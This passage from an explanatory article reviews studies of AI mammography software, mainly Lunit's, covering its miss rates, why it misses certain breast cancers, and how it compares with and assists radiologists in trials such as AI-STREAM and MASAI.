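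The study also cannot show whether radiologists would have done better than the program on the same mammograms. A radiologist who already knows that a woman has cancer has an easier task than one who reads her mammogram among hundreds of normal ones, so the 353 cancers that radiologists could see, or 85.3 percent, cannot be fairly compared with the 287 that the program detected. Radiologists would probably have missed some of the 353 in routine work.

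A fair comparison of AI with radiologists needs readings that the radiologists made before the diagnosis. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* has such readings for 454 cancers in the opposite breast of women who had already had breast cancer. In routine care, radiologists detected 243 of them (53.5 percent) on mammograms, sometimes with the help of ultrasound. An AI-CAD program working alone detected 271 (59.7 percent).

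| | Radiologists detected | Radiologists missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI detected | 205 | 66 | 271 |
| AI missed | 38 | 145 | 183 |
| Total | 243 | 211 | 454 |

The AI missed 183 of the 454 cancers, a higher share than in Kim's study, but it still detected more than the radiologists did. It found 66 that they missed, and they found 38 that it missed. You couldn't see this from the AI's miss rate alone. Because all 454 cases were cancers, they can't show whether the AI's extra detections came with more false alarms.

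## Which cancers the AI passes over, and why

Kim and colleagues found that the AI missed cancers more often in dense breasts and when tumours were small, but these factors do not explain why it missed any particular cancer. In a separate study, published in *Radiology* in June 2025, Ok Hee Woo, Sung Eun Song and colleagues at Korea University looked for a reason for each miss. They ran Lunit's program on the mammograms of 1,082 consecutive women with 1,097 invasive cancers, according to RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* The program missed 154 of the cancers, or 14 percent. As in Kim's study, a cancer counted as missed if the program did not mark its location.

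### The reasons for 154 misses

Three radiologists first judged whether each cancer was "actionable", meaning suspicious enough on the mammogram to need follow-up, or "under threshold". They did not know which cancers the AI had missed, Yee reports in *Particular breast cancer features contribute to AI-mammography misses*. Of the 154 misses, 95 (61.7 percent) were actionable. Radiologists who knew about the misses then reviewed the images again and settled on a reason for each miss.

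Yee gives the reasons for the 95 actionable misses. A blog post with the same title as the paper, *Invasive Breast Cancers Missed by AI Screening of Mammograms* (2025), gives percentages for all 154 misses. These convert to whole numbers that add up correctly, and subtracting Yee's figures gives the breakdown for the other 59.

| Reason for the miss | Actionable | Under threshold | All |
|---|---|---|---|
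| Dense tissue over the tumour | 56 | 55 | 111 |
| Position outside the usual gland area | 22 | 3 | 25 |
| Architectural distortion | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Amorphous calcifications | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 59 | 154 |

In half of the dense-tissue cases, the radiologists also saw nothing they would have acted on, so better software might find few more of these cancers in the same images. The other three reasons account for 43 misses, of which 39 were actionable. In those 39, the mammogram showed enough for a person to notice the cancer, and a program could in principle learn to do the same.

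These reasons are judgements made in hindsight, since nobody outside Lunit can inspect the network. The table gives only one reason for each miss, although small size and dense tissue can both make the same tumour hard to detect. It does not list small size at all, yet about 126 of the 154 missed cancers measured 2 centimetres or less.

### Dense tissue and small size

Hall and the blog post give the percentage of missed cancers and of detected cancers that had certain features. Approximate counts and miss rates can be calculated from these percentages.

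| | Missed | Detected | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense breast | 131 | 651 | 16.8% |
| Breast not dense | 23 | 292 | 7.3% |
| Tumour of 2 cm or less | 126 | 575 | 18.0% |
| Tumour over 2 cm | 28 | 368 | 7.1% |

Hall applies the size percentages to tumours larger than 2 centimetres, which reverses the finding. In the same article, Hall quotes Woo's team as saying that the missed tumours tended to be 2 centimetres or smaller, and RSNA and ecancer agree.

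The program missed cancers in dense breasts a little more than twice as often as in other breasts. One of the missed cancers was in a 42-year-old woman with no symptoms. Her mammogram showed an irregular mass with spikes radiating from it, partly hidden by dense tissue, and all three radiologists classed it as suspicious. The program scored the mass too low to mark it. Ultrasound and MRI showed that it measured 1.1 centimetres, and it was a grade 3 invasive cancer. Grade describes how abnormal the cells look under a microscope, on a scale from 1 to 3, and grade 3 cancers tend to grow fastest.

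The AI missed small tumours at 2.5 times the rate of larger ones. The corresponding odds ratio is 2.9, lower than the nearly five in Kim's study. The two ratios may differ because the 2.9 is not adjusted for breast density and Woo's team excluded DCIS.

A small tumour is harder for the program to find on a mammogram because its shadow is fainter and covers fewer points of the image. If a round tumour one centimetre across adds 0.05 to the total absorption along a line through its centre, a tumour half as wide adds only 0.025, and its shadow covers a quarter of the area.

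Other tumours are faint because they absorb only slightly more X-ray radiation than fat does, so they can be hard to see even in a fatty breast. *Strengths and challenges of the artificial intelligence* attributes an AI's failure to detect 254 lesions to their small size, a density close to that of fat, or both.

The AI can miss larger tumours too. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review, describes seven invasive cancers that Transpara missed in a set of 9,581 screening examinations. Three measured 7 millimetres or less, three measured 20 millimetres, and the size of the seventh was unknown. Six of the seven appeared as spiky masses in dense breasts, much like the one in the 42-year-old woman.

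### Faint signs

Thirteen of the misses in Woo's study were architectural distortions, which often appear without a distinct lump, so there may be no bright spot for a filter to detect. The evidence is in the direction of many thin lines across a wide area, and healthy tissue also contains many thin lines.

Breast360's *Study Identifies Factors that Lead to AI-missed Breast Cancers* explains that the five amorphous calcifications were specks without a clearly defined shape. Such specks are usually also faint. A filter that gives a total of 400 for a speck 50 units brighter than the surrounding tissue gives only 40 for one 5 units brighter, and random variation in the image can easily produce a total that large.

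These programs generally detect calcifications well. In *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, the study that reported the seven Transpara misses, the program gave high-risk scores to every cancer that appeared mainly as calcifications. In Woo's study, the AI had trouble with a particular kind of calcification that lacks sharp edges.

Radiologists have difficulty with many of the same signs. Brodsky, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) list what reviewers most often find when they re-examine mammograms that radiologists read as negative before a cancer diagnosis. The list includes subtle distortion, small lesions, isolated calcifications and asymmetries that show on only one view. They add that most such false negatives are not due to radiologist error.

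A radiologist can often compare a mammogram with one from a previous year, which helps show that a faint distortion is new. The version of Lunit's program tested in *Mammographically occult breast cancers detected with AI-based diagnosis supporting software* did not use earlier mammograms.

### Position outside the gland

Another 25 of the missed cancers lay in what Woo's team called nonmammary zones, outside the area where most of the glandular tissue is. The two most common sites were the layer of fat behind the gland and the area beneath the areola, the dark skin around the nipple. The blog post describes three cases:

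- a 60-year-old woman with a one-centimetre mass in the fat behind the gland
- a 59-year-old woman with a mass beneath the areola
- a woman with a mass high in the breast, close to the armpit

These misses are the most surprising, because a tumour surrounded by fat should be easier to see than one in the gland, and radiologists judged 22 of the 25 actionable. Few of the cancers in the training images may have been in these places, which would have given the network little chance to learn what they look like there. Beneath the areola, the milk ducts converge and normal tissue can look dense, so overlapping tissue may also contribute to the misses.

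Song advises radiologists to pay particular attention to these zones, along with dense breasts, distortions and amorphous calcifications.

### Tumour type

Pathologists also group breast cancers by the proteins on their cells. Luminal cancers have receptors for the hormones oestrogen or progesterone. HER2-enriched cancers carry unusually large amounts of HER2, a protein that promotes growth. Triple-negative cancers have neither the hormone receptors nor excess HER2. The counts below come from the blog post and match the published rates.

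| Subtype | Cancers | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luminal | 616 | 106 | 17.2% |
| Triple-negative | 83 | 12 | 14.5% |
| HER2-enriched | 398 | 36 | 9.0% |

The program cannot detect receptors on an X-ray, so the differences must come from how the tumours look or from the women who have them. Song told RSNA that HER2-positive cancers often come with calcifications and triple-negative ones tend to be larger, whereas hormone-receptor-positive cancers often show subtler signs. The difference in miss rates between luminal and HER2-enriched cancers is very unlikely to be due to chance. The AI missed 12 of 83 triple-negative cancers, but the 95 percent confidence interval, about 7 to 22 percent, is too wide to rank that group against the other two.

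The missed cancers were also less advanced on average, with lower grades and lower levels of Ki-67, a protein found in dividing cells. Cancer had reached the lymph nodes in 18.2 percent of missed cases, compared with 31.1 percent of detected cases. The women with missed cancers were younger, with a mean age of 49.7 compared with 55.1, probably because younger women tend to have denser breasts.

Woo's team cautioned that their patients were not typical. More than 70 percent had dense breasts, and more than 40 percent had findings in BI-RADS category 5, the most suspicious category before a biopsy. The dense breasts would tend to raise the overall miss rate, while the category 5 findings would tend to lower it.

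### Cancers on which AI and radiologists disagreed

None of this shows whether the AI misses cancers that radiologists would see or only those on mammograms that are hard for everyone to read. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined that question through cases where the AI and radiologists disagreed about recalling a patient. Its researchers started with 1,829 mammography examinations from six European institutions, which 39 radiologists had read for earlier studies, and ran Lunit's program on them. One of the researchers worked for ScreenPoint Medical, the maker of Transpara.

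A cancer counted as missed by the AI if the AI scored it below 10 and at least one radiologist had flagged it. It counted as missed by humans if the AI scored it 10 or more and at least one radiologist had not flagged it. Exclusions left 15 cancers missed by the AI and 11 missed by humans. Fourteen other radiologists then described the images without knowing whether the AI or humans had missed each cancer.

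The cancers that the AI missed had a median size of 9 millimetres, compared with 21 millimetres for those that humans missed. The radiologists reported "no visible lesion" in 29.0 percent of their readings of the AI's misses and 15.6 percent of those of the human misses. They saw suspicious calcifications in 13.8 percent of readings of the AI's misses and 28.6 percent of those of the human misses. The researchers suggest that humans mostly overlooked larger abnormalities or dismissed calcifications as benign, while the AI mostly detected something but scored it too low.

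In this study, the AI classed the breast as dense in 5 of its own 15 misses and in 8 of the 11 human misses. The researchers thought density might hamper the AI slightly less than it hampers people.

Twenty-six cancers are too few to provide much more than a hint. The 14 radiologists' 364 readings were repeated descriptions of the same 26 lesions, and the readers often disagreed with one another. Ten of the 11 cancers that humans missed came from a single hospital in Padua. The data also didn't include each cancer's location, so one radiologist measured the finding that most readers had pointed to.

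The median of 21 millimetres for cancers missed by humans looks especially unreliable. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the median was 11 millimetres for the 13 cancers that an AI flagged and the radiologist reading after it dismissed.

A much larger British study, *Comparing Prognostic Factors of Cancers Identified by Artificial Intelligence* (Oberije, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), found no such contrast. It compared an AI with the first human reader on 2,011 cancers, and the two detected similar proportions whatever the tumour's size, grade, invasiveness or spread to the lymph nodes. Several of the researchers worked for Kheiron Medical Technologies, an AI company. The study did not test Lunit's program, which could still have a weakness for small tumours, but the result counts against treating that weakness as a general property of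 AI.

### Tumours that leave no visible trace

A network could still detect some occult cancers if the image contains patterns too faint or too spread out for people to see. *Mammographically occult breast cancers* tested this in 2022 with version 1.1.1.0 of Lunit's program. One of the study's researchers worked for Lunit.

The study covered 1,890 breast cancer patients in Seoul, of whom 128 had occult cancers. The program gave 49 of these cancers a score above 10 and marked the right place in 40, or 31.3 percent of the 128. Luck is unlikely to explain this, because random marks would mostly have landed in the wrong place, and the program found 33 of the 40 cancers on both views of the breast.

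Of the nine wrong marks, four were on uneven glandular tissue, two were on images with the brightness set wrongly, and one was on a lymph node to which the cancer had spread. The other two were on normal tissue, for no clear reason.

It is less certain that the tumours were truly invisible. A single radiologist had read each mammogram to decide whether the cancer was occult, and a second might have spotted some of the 40. The tumours the AI detected were larger than those it missed, averaging 17.0 against 13.4 millimetres on ultrasound. Nearly half of the women whose tumours it detected could feel a lump, compared with about one in nine of the others. Many of the detected tumours were sizeable and lay behind dense tissue, and they may have disturbed the image enough for the AI to detect them.

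A lower threshold would not have helped with most of the other 88 cancers. Lowering the threshold from 10 to 2 would have raised the number detected from 40 to 50. At scores of 2 or less, the heat map shows almost nothing, so nobody could tell whether the program had found the right place.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI helps out with spotting interval breast cancers* describes a study with a similar pattern. The AI located a smaller share of the interval cancers with no visible sign at screening than of those with some sign.

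MRI depends on different properties of tissue, so it does not have this limit. In the 2022 study, MRI showed the tumour in 93 of the 96 women who had a scan. These included 61 of the 63 women whose cancers both the radiologist and the AI had missed on the mammogram.

### How much a miss matters to the patient

If the AI mostly misses small, slow-growing cancers, its misses might do less harm than expected from their number. *Long-term prognostic implications of AI-detected versus AI-undetected breast cancers on mammography* compared outcomes for the two groups of patients. According to OC Academy's *Does AI Detect More Lethal Types of Breast Cancer?* (2026), Kim HJ and colleagues wrote the paper, and European Radiology published it on 2 April 2026. Lunit, which made the software, has the abstract on its website but doesn't name the researchers or their funding there.

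The researchers ran the program on the mammograms of 879 women who were diagnosed with invasive breast cancer in 2013. It detected 83 percent of the cancers and missed about 150. Among the women whose cancers it detected, the cancer came back in 11 percent and 7 percent died, compared with 5 percent and 1 percent among the women whose cancers it missed.

Women whose cancers the AI had missed therefore did better, but the groups differed from the start. To allow for that, the researchers used propensity score matching. A propensity score is the probability

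e(x) = P(the AI detects the cancer | x)

where x stands for a woman's characteristics, in this case 29 of them, covering her health, her tumour and her treatment. The researchers matched women from the two groups who had similar scores, so that the groups they compared had a similar mix of characteristics.

After matching, the hazard ratio was 1.7 for recurrence or death (95 percent confidence interval 0.8 to 3.9) and 4.1 for death from any cause (0.5 to 38.1). A hazard ratio compares how quickly events happen in two groups. A value of 1 means no difference, and here a value above 1 means a worse outcome for women with AI-detected cancers.

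Neither result was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the AI may preferentially detect aggressive tumours. This is consistent with Woo's study, in which the cancers the AI detected had higher grades and had spread to the lymph nodes more often. RSNA reports that the interval cancers an AI could mark on earlier screening images tended to be larger and were more likely to have reached the lymph nodes.

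The matched comparison does not establish that the two groups had equal survival. One percent of about 150 women is one or two deaths, far too few for a precise estimate, and the interval from 0.5 to 38.1 is so wide that it rules out very little.

A larger problem is that these misses delayed no one's treatment. Doctors had already diagnosed all 879 women, and the researchers ran the software on the old mammograms years later. In screening, a miss can delay the diagnosis until the next examination or until the woman notices a lump, and by then a one-centimetre tumour with a good outlook may have grown and spread. The same caution applies to Breast360's remark that patients with AI-missed cancers may have a favourable prognosis and need less surgery in the armpit.

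Cancers that leave no trace on a mammogram are not always slow-growing. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* covers 46 interval cancers. Radiologists who re-examined the screening images found no sign of 19 of them. Fifteen of those 19 were invasive with a recorded grade, and all 15 were grade 2 or 3. Most were found more than a year after screening, so some may have been tiny or absent at the time.

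The harm also depends on whether a radiologist catches what the program misses. The 95 actionable cancers in Woo's study suggest that radiologists would catch many, but those radiologists judged the images without seeing a reassuring AI result. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an experiment with 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI gave a false negative. On those 14, radiologists working without the AI had a sensitivity 32 percent higher than those using it. The number of cases is small, but the result is relevant to whether radiologists should look at the AI's output before or after reading the images themselves. Song recommends looking at the output first and then re-examining the areas where the AI tends to fail. Lunit's instructions put the radiologist's own reading first, so a falsely low score is less likely to influence it.

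## How the miss rate compares with other studies and with radiologists

Lunit's program missed 30.7 percent of the cancers in Kim's study and 14 percent in Woo's, which counted only invasive ones. In other studies its miss rate ranges from about 10 to 40 percent. The lowest rate comes from *Breast Cancers Detected and Missed by AI-CAD* (Chang, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), which analysed a Korean screening trial called AI-STREAM. The highest comes from *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, which studied 454 patients who developed cancer in the opposite breast after treatment for a first one. *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* (Kwon, Chang and colleagues) studied younger Korean women having their first digital mammogram at two health centres. RSNA's *AI May Improve Cancer Detection After Mastectomy* describes a study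 of women who had already had one breast removed.

| Study | Women | Cancers | Missed by the AI | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Screening, mean age 60 | 148 | 15 | 10.1% |
| *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* | Test cases for British readers | 328 | 41 | 12.5% |
| Woo's team | Invasive cancer already diagnosed | 1,097 | 154 | 14.0% |
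| Kim and colleagues | Cancer already diagnosed | 414 | 127 | 30.7% |
| Kwon and colleagues | First screening, mean age 44 | 143 | 47 | 32.9% |
| RSNA | Surveillance after mastectomy | 111 | 38 | 34.2% |
| *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* | Surveillance after a first breast cancer | 454 | 183 | 40.3% |

The software version explains little of this spread. Diagnostic Imaging's *Mammography Study Reveals Mixed Results with Standalone AI Assessment for Post-Mastectomy Surveillance* reports that the mastectomy study used the same version as Chang's team. But the miss rate was 34.2 percent in the mastectomy study and 10.1 percent in Chang's.

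### Why the miss rates differ

The miss rate depends a lot on how doctors found the cancers. In the study of the opposite breast, many women had ultrasound alongside their mammograms. Radiologists missed 211 of the 454 cancers on the mammogram, and doctors found these by ultrasound, MRI, other scans or physical examination. The researchers then ran the AI on each woman's most recent mammogram, so nearly half the cancers it was tested on were ones radiologists had already missed on a mammogram. Kim's group also included cancers of this sort, 61 of which radiologists could not see on the mammogram. When women have only mammograms, most such tumours are not counted at first.

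These cancers do show up if researchers follow the women for long enough. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography AI on the screening examinations of 115,973 British women and followed them for 39 months, long enough to include the next three-yearly screening. The counts below are calculated from the detection rates they report for each kind of cancer.

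| Cancers counted | Number | Flagged by the AI | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the first screening | 876 | 800 | 91.3% |
| Also those found between screenings | 1,212 | 884 | 72.9% |
| Also those found at the next screening | 2,001 | 1,082 | 54.1% |

The AI's miss rate rises from 8.7 percent in the first row to 45.9 percent in the last, although every mammogram keeps the same score. The first row understates the miss rate because it includes only cancers that the human readers had caught. The last row may overstate it, since some of those tumours may have been tiny or absent three years earlier.

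Radiologists also appear to miss more cancers when follow-up is longer. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the German screening programme, but the programme detected 69.9 to 71.7 percent of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

Age, density and follow-up probably all contribute to the gap between the two Korean screening studies. The women in Kwon's study had a mean age of 43.5, and radiologists classed 87.1 percent of them as having dense breasts, compared with 67.5 percent in Chang's study, AI-STREAM. Kwon's team also looked for cancers in the national registry, which includes women treated at other hospitals, while Chang's team used the screening hospitals' records. All three differences would raise the miss rate in Kwon's study, but the published figures are not enough to separate their effects.

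The threshold and the location rule matter less here. Most of these studies used Lunit's default threshold of 10. On the British test cases, lowering it to 4.5 reduced missed cancers from 41 to 30 out of 328. The program missed 11.3 percent of the breasts with cancer when location was ignored, and 12.5 percent of the cancers when the mark had to be in the right place.

Requiring the AI's mark to match the tumour's location made a bigger difference for Google's AI. At the two screening services that had outlines of the tumours, this requirement lowered its sensitivity from 61 to 55 percent. Of the interval cancers it flagged, it marked the correct location in only 58.1 percent. A location rule therefore has the most effect in studies with many cancers that nobody saw at the time. In Kim's study, the rule accounted for only two misses, so the mix of cancers is a much more likely reason for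 the high miss rate.

### The AI-STREAM screening trial

AI-STREAM enrolled women aged 40 and over who attended South Korea's national screening programme at six university hospitals in 2021 and 2022. It used nearly the same version of Lunit's software as Kim's study, with the same threshold. The abstract of the 2026 paper gives enough figures to rebuild the table of counts.

| | AI flagged | AI cleared | Total |
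|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 133 | 15 | 148 |
| No cancer | 1,402 | 22,995 | 24,397 |
| Total | 1,535 | 23,010 | 24,545 |

In the table, the program's sensitivity is 89.9 percent (133 / 148) and its specificity is 94.3 percent (22,995 / 24,397). The denominators add up to 24,545 because two of the trial's 24,543 women had cancer in both breasts and count twice. The program raised about 1,400 false alarms, more than ten for every cancer it detected.

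Because the table includes healthy women, it also shows how likely cancer was after each result. About 1 in 166 women overall had cancer, compared with 1 in 12 of those the AI flagged and about 1 in 1,500 of those it cleared. If the AI had missed 30.7 percent of the cancers, as in Kim's study, the chance of cancer after a clear result would still have been only about 1 in 500.

The chance of cancer also rose with the score. Among women with dense breasts whose scores were in the lowest band above the threshold, fewer than 3 in 100 had cancer.

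Choosing a threshold also requires a sample with a realistic share of healthy women. *Revolutionising breast imaging with artificial intelligence*, a set of abstracts from the European Society of Radiology, includes an experiment with Lunit's program on 22,608 British mammograms. The researchers drew samples from the full set and picked thresholds that recalled 5 percent of each sample. When 15 percent of the women in a sample had cancer, the resulting threshold recalled only about 0.5 percent of women in the full set.

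AI-STREAM's miss rate of 10.1 percent is uncertain and probably too low. With 15 misses among 148 cancers, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 16 percent. The researchers followed the women for at least one year, but South Korea screens every two years, so some missed cancers may not have been counted yet. They plan to link the data to the national cancer registry and announce final results after 2026. Suppose the registry adds 30 cancers and the program had flagged 10 of them. The miss rate would rise to 35 of 178, or 19.7 percent.

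The trial's main purpose was to compare radiologists with and without the AI. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)* (Chang, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a radiologist with more than ten years' experience in breast imaging read each mammogram and recorded a decision, which the system locked. The AI's score and marks then appeared, and the radiologist recorded a second decision. Separately, general radiologists read the same mammograms in a simulation that had no effect on the women's care.

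| Reading | Cancers found | Women recalled | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast radiologist | 123 | 1,100 | 977 |
| Breast radiologist with AI | 140 | 1,113 | 973 |
| General radiologist | 95 | 1,548 | 1,453 |
| General radiologist with AI | 120 | 1,690 | 1,570 |
| AI alone | 133 | 1,535 | 1,402 |

With the AI, the breast radiologists found 17 more cancers, 11 of them invasive, and raised four fewer false alarms. The general radiologists found 25 more cancers but also raised 117 more false alarms.

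The 2025 paper's count for the AI alone is 128 cancers, because it includes only those in women whom the radiologists recalled. The later paper adds five that the AI flagged but the radiologists missed. They had apparently seen the AI's mark in these cases and decided against recall. The radiologists found 12 cancers that the AI missed, and both missed three.

The design favours the breast radiologists over the AI alone. If a radiologist recalled a woman, she had further tests, which revealed any cancer. If only the AI flagged her, she had no further tests, and the trial counted her cancer only if a doctor at the same hospital diagnosed it during follow-up. Some of the 1,402 false alarms may therefore have been early cancers.

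The comparison with and without AI has a different weakness, because every radiologist looked twice. A second look may catch something even without AI, and a radiologist who expects a second look may be less careful on the first. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes it hard to isolate the AI's contribution.

### The AI alone against radiologists

Kwon and colleagues compared the AI's results with radiologists' original reports. The radiologists found 100 of the 143 cancers and the AI found 96, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The counts below for extremely dense breasts were calculated by subtraction.

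| Breast density | Cancers | Found by radiologists | Found by AI | Radiologists' recall rate | AI's recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B (not dense) | 18 | 14 | 14 | 13.6% | 4.0% |
| C (heterogeneously dense) | 66 | 50 | 42 | 22.2% | 6.5% |
| D (extremely dense) | 59 | 36 | 40 | 25.5% | 8.6% |
| All | 143 | 100 | 96 | 22.5% | 7.1% |

The AI and the radiologists both did best in breasts that were not dense. The radiologists found more cancers in density category C and the AI found more in category D, but neither difference was statistically significant. The AI raised far fewer false alarms, with a specificity of 93.0 percent against the radiologists' 77.6 percent.

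That advantage is due in large part to how often these radiologists called for further checks. Their recall rate of 22.5 percent was five times that of the breast radiologists in AI-STREAM. They were reading first mammograms, with no earlier images to compare, and Kwon's team counted "probably benign" findings as positive. In AI-STREAM, by contrast, the AI raised more false alarms than the breast radiologists did, at 5.7 percent of women without cancer versus 4.0 percent.

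The mastectomy study, led by Jung Min Chang of Seoul National University Hospital, covered 4,184 women without symptoms. The AI's sensitivity was 65.8 percent and the radiologists' was 55.0 percent. The published totals show how much the AI's and the radiologists' detections overlapped.

| | Radiologists found | Radiologists missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI found | 57 | 16 | 73 |
| AI missed | 4 | 34 | 38 |
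| Total | 61 | 50 | 111 |

The AI found 12 more cancers overall than the radiologists, but its specificity was 91.5 percent, compared with their 98.1 percent. Among the 4,073 women without cancer, that means roughly 350 false alarms for the AI and 80 for the radiologists, or about 22 more false alarms for each additional cancer found. Chang says the AI's specificity was lower partly because it could not compare a mammogram with earlier ones or one view with another.

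Ultrasound or MRI found 30 of the 38 cancers that the AI had missed, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The researchers concluded that a negative result from this version of the program might not be enough on its own.

In the study of 454 cancers in the opposite breast, the AI detected 59.7 percent and the radiologists 53.5 percent. The researchers also ran the program on 454 women of similar age and breast density whose cancer had not returned. It flagged 28 of them, a specificity of 93.8 percent. Radiologists had read 25 of those 28 mammograms as negative, so recalling women based on the AI alone would have brought some back unnecessarily.

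Of the 38 cancers that only the radiologists found, 26 were in women whose first operation had removed the tumour but kept the rest of the breast. The researchers suggest that radiologists are better than the AI at recognising distortion after surgery. That explanation is puzzling because the new cancers were in the other breast. The radiologists may have benefited from comparing the two breasts, which they cannot do after a mastectomy.

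The program may also detect some cancers earlier. It had marked the right place on previous mammograms for 81 of the 271 cancers it detected, and the earliest mark for each came a median of 13.3 months before diagnosis.

*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* has the largest group of human readers, 1,258 British readers who had completed its test sets as part of routine quality checks. When the cancer's location also had to be correct, the average reader found 83.2 percent of the cancers and the AI found 87.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI's specificity was clearly higher, at 87.4 percent against 79.2 percent. The organisers had chosen difficult cases, and more than a quarter of the breasts contained cancer, so the readers' false-alarm rate would not apply to ordinary screening. Lunit funded the study but took no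 part in producing it.

Kelly and colleagues, many of whom worked at Google, compared the company's AI with the first of the two people who read each mammogram. Over the full 39 months, the AI's sensitivity was 54.1 percent and the first reader's was 43.7 percent. The AI would have recalled 6.5 percent of women, compared with 5.5 percent for the first reader.

Part of the AI's lead came from cancers that doctors diagnosed months or years later, and its marks on those were often in the wrong place. If the location results from two of the services held at all five, requiring a correctly placed mark would remove roughly 130 of the AI's 1,082 detections. The researchers could not apply the same requirement to the human readers because they had not marked their findings digitally.

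### Radiologists working with AI in the MASAI trial

MASAI avoids the problem of the second look by randomly assigning women to one of two ways of reading mammograms. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results for 105,915 Swedish women who attended screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, the AI system Transpara sorted the mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

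| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether AI support would lead to more interval cancers. The researchers decided in advance to accept an interval-cancer rate up to 20 percent higher than with standard reading. The observed rate was 12 percent lower, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval stayed just within the limit of 1.20, so AI-supported reading met the trial's criterion.

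The result does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. The ecancer report nevertheless presents the 12 percent difference as a reduction due to AI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly calls it nonsignificant. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger than 2 centimetres or otherwise more advanced (38 against 48), but the researchers reported these counts only descriptively.

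The higher sensitivity is statistically significant but hard to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, yet only 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of tumours, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Chance may explain some of the difference. If it doesn't, the group without AI probably had dozens of cancers that were still undetected after two years. Some would turn up at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of the three published MASAI analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

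MASAI tested one AI program with one type of mammography equipment in one country, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Using the program reduced the reading workload by 44 percent. Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing radiologists, since at least one still read every mammogram.

Kim's study could not have answered the question studied in MASAI, because its count of 127 misses does not show how many of the women whose cancers the AI missed would have been recalled by a radiologist anyway, or how many cancers a radiologist would have found only because of the AI.

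### How readers respond to the AI's advice

A second analysis of MASAI in ESR compares radiologists' decisions on mammograms with similar AI scores. The radiologists in the group without AI never saw the scores. For scores of 1 to 9, the researchers estimated what a single reader in that group would have decided.

| AI score | Recalled, with AI | Recalled, without AI | Cancers found per 1,000, with AI | Cancers found per 1,000, without AI |
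|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.50% | 0.61% | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 8 or 9 | 2.29% | 1.58% | 3.94 | 2.75 |
| 10 | 14.41% | 9.44% | 77.23 | 60.34 |

For every 1,000 women with a score of 10, radiologists recalled about 50 more when they had the AI's help. Of those, 17 had cancer and 33 did not. Among women with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists recalled slightly fewer with the AI, and the number of cancers they found did not change significantly. But they found so few cancers at those scores that a small increase in missed cancers could easily go undetected.

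Radiologists also did not catch some cancers that the AI had located. A panel reviewed the screening mammograms of the 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group and judged that 59 showed no sign of cancer, 14 showed minimal signs and 9 were misses. The AI had marked the right place in 15 of the last 23. Radiologists might have caught those 15 by giving the AI's marks more weight, but this would also have caused more false alarms.

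*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a French study published in January 2026, tested these reactions directly. It used the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had a total of 95 cancers. The first reader was either one of five radiologists or Breast-SlimView, a program from Hera-MI, which employed one of the researchers. Four other radiologists then read every case with the first reader's marks in view. For each case, a random draw determined whether the marks came from the AI or a person and whether the second reader knew which. All the marks were boxes, so their shape didn't reveal their source.

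| First reader | Sensitivity of first reading | Sensitivity after second reading | Specificity of first reading | Specificity after second reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 83.6% | 85.2% | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| Radiologist | 84.3% | 90.7% | 84.5% | 83.6% |

A second radiologist raised sensitivity by more than six percentage points after a human first reading, but after an AI first reading mostly removed false alarms and added little to sensitivity. The gain after AI was small partly because the second readers dismissed 13 correct AI marks, which offset some of the cancers they found that AI had missed. The first-reading figures cover all the cases, while the final figures cover only about half for each type of first reader, so small differences could come from the cases themselves.

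The second readers did not simply defer to the AI. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reading came from the AI (odds ratio 2.14, 95 percent confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15). Second readers also corrected the first reader more often when they knew who or what it was (19.1 percent of cases against 13.6 percent).

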